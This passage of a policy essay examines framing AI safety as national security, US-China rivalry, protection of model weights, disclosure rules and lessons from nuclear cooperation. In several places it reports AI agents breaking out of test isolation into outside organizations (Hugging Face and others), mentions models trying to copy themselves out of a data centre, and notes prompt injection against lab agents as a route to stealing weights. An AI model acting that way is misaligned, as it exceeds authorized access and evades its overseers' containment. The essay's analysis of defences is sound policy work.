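The evidence on motive is mixed. Closed labs would have to pay for any rule that required better protection of weights, and the June 2026 directive against foreign access hit a closed lab. Defenders of open models have also used China as an argument, as Andreessen Horowitz did against the California bill SB 1047. So far the bills that deal with both open weights and China are modest. The China FIREWALL Act, which Gottheimer and the Republican Nick LaLota introduced in October 2026, would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them.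 It would not restrict private users, and American open models could gain as much from it as closed ones.

The dispute began over safety and market power, and fear of China has made it harder to settle. Tests can address concerns about misuse, which apply equally to open models from Meta and Alibaba. But a good test result does not resolve doubts about loyalty, which apply only to Alibaba.

### Engineers who defend deployed systems

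Security engineers who protect AI products in hospitals, banks and offices complain of neglect rather than bad faith. Programmers can usually fix a security hole in ordinary software by rewriting the faulty lines, but a model that leaks private data in response to a cleverly phrased request has no faulty lines to rewrite. The engineers may have to retrain it, filter its inputs and outputs, or accept the risk. Attackers can also corrupt the training data or upload a model to a public library with malicious code inside the download.

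For years the safety community mostly left this security work to others, because it concerned existing products and ordinary damage. Many engineers, in turn, regarded talk of superintelligence as science fiction. This mutual distance had nothing to do with espionage. When safety advocates did take up security, many of them meant lab security, which is only one of the three meanings of "AI security". Engineers who had expected new allies found that the newcomers were interested in a handful of companies.

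Policy has only partly followed the newcomers. The NSA reviews in the American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer introduced with the Republican Mike Lawler, would look for abilities that help with serious cyber-attacks or with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. MeriTalk's description of the bill does not mention how easily an outsider could manipulate the model after a hospital installs it. But the first of the tasks Lutnick gave CAISI was to write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, which is what the engineers want, though the center's budget is too small to do much of this work.

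The two kinds of security are also starting to overlap. Labs now let AI agents write code and run experiments on their internal systems. A prompt injection that fools such an agent could in principle be used to steal weights or research. A lab defending against a foreign intelligence service will then need the methods that engineers developed for chatbots and office software. The security frame is more likely to ease this quarrel than the other three, provided its advocates notice the overlap.

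### Objections from inside the community

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who share the fear of catastrophe. Safety researchers have objected to the way colleagues talk about China since at least 2018, when Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned against race rhetoric. One complaint is that sentences such as "China is smuggling chips to catch up" treat the country as a single actor with a single plan. In reality, smugglers want money, several Chinese companies want chips, and officials may encourage, tolerate or fail to notice the smuggling. Companies also compete with others in their own country. Google loses more when Microsoft gets scarce chips than when Alibaba does, because Google and Microsoft sell to many of the same customers.

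The objection to portraying China as a single hostile actor is about safety as much as accuracy. Readers who accept that portrayal stop looking for the Chinese officials and researchers who might want restraint, and they expect every agreement to fail.

Others in the community reply that the shorthand is often fair. American companies obey American law, pay American taxes and would probably serve the American state in a war. Governments have shaped the industry from the start. The American military and space programmes bought many of the early computer chips, and Taiwan's government put up about half the money for TSMC, which now makes most of the advanced ones. This reply has become stronger since the objection first appeared. Washington can now switch off a company's model by letter, and Beijing proposes to license the export of weights, so the companies no longer act separately from their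 governments.

Claims about theft still need to be precise. In their September 2026 advisory, American agencies wrote only that the Chinese government was likely aware of the distillation campaigns. Two months later Wiblin wrote that it seems "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American companies, giving it more access to frontier models than the American government has. This is possible, but few cases of stolen weights are publicly known, none has a proven link to China, and a busy congressional aide could easily repeat his sentence as fact. Imprecise claims of this sort can also lead staff to leave a lab, as when Yao Shunyu gave Anthropic's statements about China as one reason for leaving.

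Leicht raised a different internal objection in early 2025, when many safety advocates were changing their vocabulary. He imagined Paul, a head of AI security, going to Congress and resembling Saul, the head of AI safety members already know. Leicht wrote that Paul will need to explain the difference, and his answer "cannot be 'security sounds great to Republicans'". If members conclude that the security argument is the safety argument in disguise, they will trust neither argument.

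The security frame contributed more to this dispute within the safety community than to the community's disputes with outsiders. Ethics scholars, open-source developers and security engineers would have disagreed with the community anyway, but its internal critics object to the frame itself or to the earlier narrative of an AI race.

### What the frame won

The best reply to all these critics is that advocates need someone in power to listen. One reader of Leicht's essay argued that safety is about the harm we might do to others, which is a moral question, while security is about the harm others might do to us. He thought that with governments now so hard-headed, only security concerns would make states cooperate. The 2024 argument for reaching Republicans through security officials rested on a similar judgment.

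In early 2025 this was plausible. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on his first day in office, and the American safety institute's future was in doubt after reports of planned mass layoffs at its parent agency. A center that tested models for weapons risks and examined Chinese systems survived, and it is hard to imagine an institute for AI fairness doing so. Later, the House Select Committee on China heard OpenAI's complaints about DeepSeek, and members of Congress from both parties wrote to the labs about protecting their models from Chinese agents.

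By late 2026 AI safety clearly had support beyond security officials. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, want the government to keep safety rules for AI even if they slow development. He counts the Republican senators Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn among the leaders of the push to act. Asked what moved Congress, he puts two events ahead of Chinese espionage. One is the break-in by OpenAI's own AI agents at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The other is the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone. Both concern AI companies losing control or failing to take danger seriously, which is the safety community's original argument. Wiblin advocates for that argument, so he has some reason to prefer this explanation. But he also supports legislation to protect model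 weights, and could easily have given the Chinese threat more credit.

The security frame has yet to produce much legislation. Wiblin thinks measures popular in both parties could win 70, 80 or even 90 Senate votes. His leading example is a law that would make companies secure their model weights before they train more powerful models, but he names no bill that would do this. The clearest existing rule about weights is in California's frontier AI law, which requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased models from theft. Democrats passed the rule as part of a law on catastrophic risk, and it covers theft by people of any nationality.

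The bills with bipartisan support in Washington deal with related subjects. Gottheimer and Lawler's American AI Security Act would let the NSA examine a model for 30 days, extendable by another 30, and would generally make release depend on carrying out the agency's recommendations. The NSA's role gives the bill a strong security character, though its aim is to stop dangerous models from reaching users. Lau and colleagues report that House leaders from both parties favoured adding chip export restrictions to the annual defence bill, and the scandal over Huang gave that effort momentum. Three House members from both parties also founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which aims to curb AI's dangers "without sacrificing American leadership". Its plans for responding to AI incidents draw on members' contacts in the intelligence community.

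Suspicion of China has the most political force on chips, and restricting chips costs the labs nothing. Protecting weights would cost the labs money and slow them down, so it would be a harder test of how much the argument can achieve. Passing a bill would also be fairly hard in the new Congress. Democrats will have 56 senators in January 2027, so a bill needs at least four Republicans to get past a filibuster and eleven to override a veto. Democrats hold at least 259 seats in the House, where an override needs 290 votes if every member votes.

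The security frame should be judged by whether it wins votes from Republicans who oppose compulsory safety testing. If eleven such senators supported a strong rule on model weights, the frame would have achieved something no other argument had. If the only Republican votes came from members like Hawley, who already want to regulate AI companies, the safety community would have given up some of its neutrality for votes it already had.

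## Ways to secure AI labs with less securitization

The safety community may be able to win support for lab security without giving up so much neutrality. Most of the protections RAND recommends for model weights work the same way whoever the thief is, so advocates can ask for them without mentioning China. Lawmakers can also choose who sets the rules and how much the public learns. If the side effects of securing a lab depend partly on these choices, some approaches should do less harm than others.

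### Threats without a country

A lab planning its defences could list possible attackers without naming a country. The list would include criminals, insiders, any state's intelligence service and the lab's own AI systems. RAND already defines its five classes of attackers by their resources, and California's frontier AI law covers theft by anyone. The defences would stay almost the same, but the public case for them would change. Chinese-born engineers would have less reason to feel accused, and Beijing would have less to resent. In the race model, a security campaign can backfire by raising hostility, so security that doesn't raise it is a clear gain.

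AI systems belong on the list because some have broken into real organizations without permission. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face when they were supposed to be isolated for a test of their hacking ability. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organizations during tests it had set up wrongly.

Security clearances and nationality checks would not have prevented either incident, because both were failures to contain AI agents. Keeping thieves away from the weights is a different problem, but some defences help with both. For example, a hardware cap on how fast data can leave the data centre delays a spy and a model trying to copy itself equally. A lab that plans for both threats has a reason to spend on such barriers before it starts screening staff by origin. It would still have to monitor the people with access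 to the weights, and that monitoring could expose a whistleblower of any nationality.

An argument for lab security can still be alarming if it doesn't name a country. In *The Blind Spot in AI Governance*, Arguello warns of "malicious actors" in general, but she also calls model weights the "fissile core" of AI. In 1946 the US government responded to the danger of actual fissile material by making it a state monopoly. Language like hers might avoid harming relations with China but still encourage government control.

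Country-neutral language may also attract less money and urgency. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite Buzan and Wæver's argument that people rally around a state more durably than around humanity, perhaps because a state has a clear rival to define itself against. The House of Representatives has a select committee on China and no equivalent for criminals who might steal a model. However, neither the Hugging Face break-in nor Coxon's resignation, which Wiblin credits with moving Congress in 2026, involved a foreign enemy. A campaign that left out China would probably have struggled in early 2025, but since the summer of 2026 it has had an alarming example to cite.

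### Published rules instead of secret thresholds

Neutral wording does little when the only available law treats people differently by nationality, as export law did in the June dispute over Fable 5. A statute written for AI could avoid this problem.

The European Union has such a statute. Under Article 91 of its AI Act, officials can require information and documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. Under Article 92, the EU's AI Office can evaluate the model itself or, as RUSI notes, have independent experts do so. A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide sales or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

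The Act's strictest duties, including adequate cybersecurity and the reporting of serious incidents, apply to models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A developer can work out before training starts whether a model will pass that threshold. For example, 10,000 chips that each do 10^15 useful calculations a second would reach it in about 12 days. Under the June executive order, by contrast, the NSA uses a classified test to decide which models are covered.

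Published rules should mainly reduce favouritism and arbitrary control. RUSI points out that without a common standard each lab has to negotiate with the government alone, and a company that officials have just labelled a supply-chain risk has little leverage to refuse. A shared standard would make government pressure easier to resist, though it wouldn't remove it.

The published threshold relies on computing power, which is a crude measure of danger because distillation can give a small model some of a large one's abilities. European officials have to designate such models one by one. The NSA's classified test measures hacking ability directly, but if the agency published the questions, a developer that wanted to avoid review could train its model to fail them. Officials could publish the standard and keep the questions secret, as examination boards do.

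RUSI also reports that labs are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. A lab that shows the office a flaw may be giving it evidence for a fine. It is too early to say how serious this problem is, since the European Commission could enforce these rules only from August 2026.

A statute can also securitize a technology, as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did through its secrecy rules. The EU AI Act exempts systems that governments use only for national security, so it does not address the secrecy or military control that critics of the security frame fear most.

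### Closed weights, open results

A lab can mostly keep its weights separate from its safety findings, so lawmakers could use the same law to require labs to protect their weights strictly and publish test results and incidents. Brundage describes what the protection might look like. Equipment at the edge of the data centre would let through only certain kinds of requests and replies, up to a daily limit, and anything else would trigger a review. Several people would have to approve any transfer of weights, and well-funded testers would repeatedly try to break in. The lab could tighten the controls for its most sensitive models and relax them for others.

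The limit on volume would not be enough by itself for a popular product. A chatbot that gives a billion replies a day, each about 500 tokens long, sends out two terabytes daily at four bytes a token, as much data as the weights of a large model. The equipment would therefore also have to check that outgoing data looks like ordinary replies. This is much easier where researchers use a model internally and the traffic is small.

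The main drawback is slower research, as with most security. To reduce the delay, Brundage wants governments and philanthropists to pay for tools that many labs could share, such as software that lets employees query and retrain a model without being able to copy it.

Requiring labs to disclose break-ins could also improve security. Brundage observes that if a lab is hacked and the public never finds out, users and national security may suffer while the company faces no consequences. A disclosure rule would give labs a reason other than fear of China to invest in security.

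Similar rules for other companies have had modest results. In 2003, California began requiring companies to tell people when their personal data was stolen, and other states followed. Sasha Romanosky and two colleagues estimated in 2011 that these laws had cut identity theft from data breaches by about 6 percent. The effect on labs could be larger, since a few large customers and investors would be watching them closely, or smaller, since a government that steals model weights has no reason to reveal the theft by misusing them in public.

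The summer's incidents are an argument for prompt reporting. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers four days later. A lab that has lost track of its agents may well need to learn of their attacks from the victims, although the timing doesn't prove that Hugging Face's disclosure led OpenAI to identify its agents.

Disclosure can also help attackers. A thief can learn from an announcement that the defenders have noticed, and everyone else can learn that the lab is vulnerable. In America, companies listed on a stock exchange must disclose a cyber-attack within four working days of deciding that it matters to investors. To limit the risk from disclosure, the attorney general can delay publication if it would endanger national security or public safety, but an official could also use this exception to protect a favoured lab.

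Since 1976 NASA, which cannot fine pilots, has collected confidential reports of aviation errors and near misses, removed the names and published the lessons. The aviation regulator generally does not penalize pilots for unintentional violations they report to NASA within ten days. A similar body for AI could collect reports from labs that will not share them with the AI Office. It would work better for small failures than for thefts of model weights, because officials would need to know about a theft immediately and know which company was affected.

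### Managing a risk instead of beating an enemy

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells propose a larger change, in which governments would first treat AI as a risk instead of a threat and eventually handle it through ordinary politics, where officials weigh safety against other goods. Governments would then no longer have to justify security by claiming that survival is at stake, and long-term planning would replace emergency measures.

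Suppose a lab has a 10 percent chance of having its model weights stolen in a given year. One set of measures would cut the chance to 4 percent and delay each new model by a month. A further set would cut it to 3 percent and add another six months. The first set delays each model by a sixth of a month for each percentage point of risk it removes, and the second by six months, which is 36 times as much. A regulator who is managing a risk can stop after the first set and put the effort elsewhere, but an official who believes the nation's survival is at stake has no obvious place to stop.

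American documents have treated AI both as a security threat and as a subject for ordinary regulation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compared a 2019 report from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, with President Biden's 2023 executive order. The commission referred to China 696 times. Military themes made up 10.67 percent of the coded passages in its report and 1.60 percent in Biden's order, while regulation made up 3.34 percent in the report and 20.32 percent in the order. The order's main requirement for developers was to report how they trained and tested their largest models. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells consider this normal politics, much like the rules for medicines and aircraft.

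Trump's quick revocation of the order also shows that the approach can be fragile. A risk-based policy lasts only as long as the people in power think the risk is worth managing, unless Congress puts it into law.

Risk management also requires numbers that nobody has. RAND's experts disagreed so widely about state attackers that the 10 percent in the example could as easily be 2 or 50. Developers can exploit this uncertainty by choosing favorable estimates, and Khlaaf and Myers West accuse them of doing something similar with safety cases. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells worry that constant talk of risk can make insecurity seem permanent and lead people to police themselves. They also think that some measures, such as a government-controlled register of all AI systems above a certain ability, would probably need securitization first.

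They do not think national security arguments are always harmful. If a government made labs protect their weights to stop China from copying them, this would also keep dangerous models away from terrorists, which would benefit other countries. In their view, the results depend less on whom a policy is meant to protect than on how officials describe the threat and which measures they take. A risk-based policy may therefore include much of the lab security that hawks want, without the measures that assume every Chinese gain is a loss.

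### Sharing protection with a rival

Nuclear powers have sometimes helped rivals guard dangerous material. The best-documented attempt between the United States and China ended over accusations of espionage. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes that programme. Hecker directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory until 1997 and helped design the programme, so he has reason to think well of it.

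The programme began in 1994, after years of visits between scientists. American officials limited it mostly to non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear material, and six agencies and White House offices supervised it. In June 1998 American and Chinese specialists demonstrated a complete system for protecting and tracking nuclear material at a civilian institute in Beijing. Hecker had hoped to eventually extend the work to the safety of the weapons themselves, because China's warheads seemed to lack some basic protections against accidental detonation.

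The same year, a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox began to investigate whether American satellite companies had passed missile technology to China. The committee widened its inquiry to the weapons laboratories and accused China in its report of stealing warhead designs. The press reported the accusations in early 1999, and the technical exchange with China stopped. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999), a paper from the Livermore weapons laboratory, called the suspension a setback and judged that the exchange had only just begun to benefit national security.

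The accusations were partly true. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah concluded that China had obtained classified warhead information by spying, and had probably used it to inform its own designs without copying American ones. The panel also advised the government to assess the value of the scientific contacts before giving them up. According to Hecker, Congress and the government ignored this advice, and nobody has proved the claims of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

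The programme was hard to revive. Around 2004 a Chinese general asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. American officials were willing to call it legal but not beneficial. Hecker learned from Chinese colleagues that the accusations had humiliated China's weapons scientists, whose relatives suspected they had merely copied American work. Some cooperation resumed with civilian institutes. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material and removed thousands of radiation sources from other sites. Hecker does not know how much of the improved practice reached China's weapons complex, because the direct contacts never recovered.

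Official cooperation on nuclear security has since broken down again because of strategic competition between the two countries, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear dangers. Experts still meet unofficially, most recently in July 2026 at a training centre outside Beijing that the two governments opened together ten years ago.

The Chinese case is good evidence for the objection that officials may securitize an activity whatever its supporters call it. The programme was meant to make nuclear material safer, and the government had restricted it carefully, but a scandal that began with satellites still ended it. A programme on protecting model weights would be at least as vulnerable, because it would involve explaining security to a country whose companies American agencies accuse of copying models.

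Refusing to share also has drawbacks. When Harold Agnew, a former Los Alamos director, visited China's nuclear test site, Chinese specialists told him they wanted permissive action links, whose basic designs the United States had once given to the Soviet Union. Agnew supported providing them, but the US government did not. By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues suspected that Russia had helped China with the technology. If so, the refusal did not keep it from China, and the United States lost a chance to learn how well China's weapons were locked.

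RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that avoiding technical matters may be safer, and that the two countries could work on risk-management procedures and incident reporting. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 fits that advice. Specialists who meet through such talks may also find it easier to cooperate on technical questions later.

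The possible extent of technical help depends partly on the technology's complexity. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding finds that sharing complex safety technology takes close cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. Requiring several people to approve a transfer of weights is easy to explain to a rival, but hardware that keeps the weights encrypted while a chip uses them is much harder to share, since the rival would need to examine the design closely to trust it.

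A lab or government could avoid the political risk by publishing its protective methods for everyone instead of setting up a special programme for China. American officials did this with encryption. In 1997 the US standards agency invited cryptographers anywhere to submit a new cipher and to attack one another's entries in public. It chose a Belgian design, and by 2003 the American government trusted that cipher with top secret information, although its rivals could read every detail. The shared security software that Brundage proposes could reach Chinese labs in the same way, without depending on an agreement that the next scandal could end. The drawback is that American intelligence agencies would find it harder to steal Chinese models.
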